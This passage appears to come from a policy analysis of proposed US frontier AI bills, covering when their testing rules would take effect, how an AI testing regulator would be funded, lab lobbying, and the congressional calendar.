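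Most of SAFE would also take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately. At the rate METR measured, the length of task that models can complete would grow about 32-fold in that time. Some delay is unavoidable because the government would have to hire the evaluators and write the standards, but Congress could begin paying for that work before the rules took effect.

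### Passing a law and paying for it

Hashim and colleagues give no funding figure for any of the three bills. Even if the final versions named one, the regulator would still need an appropriation. An authorization can also add little to existing funding. The *American Leadership in AI Act*, an April 2026 bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, for example, would establish the existing center in law "subject to the availability of appropriations" and authorize $10 million for 2027, no more than the center already gets. A law that added many duties but no money could even reduce testing if staff had to spend their time writing rules and reviewing audits.

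Compulsory fees would be the most direct way to steady funding, if Congress let the regulator spend them. Labs would probably try to shape the terms. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill to lawmakers, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and said it could make it legally harder than it is now to stop a dangerous release. Lawmakers may still want the labs' advice, since few other people know how frontier models work, but the labs shouldn't set the budget of the agency that tests them.

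The current Congress has almost no time left to pass legislation. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by September 17, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that haven't passed expire when this Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control Congress, which should help Trahan, Schiff, Beyer and Jacobs get hearings, but the bills would normally still need President Trump's signature. If SAFE became law in January 2027 with its present timetable, most of its testing rules would take effect in July 2028.
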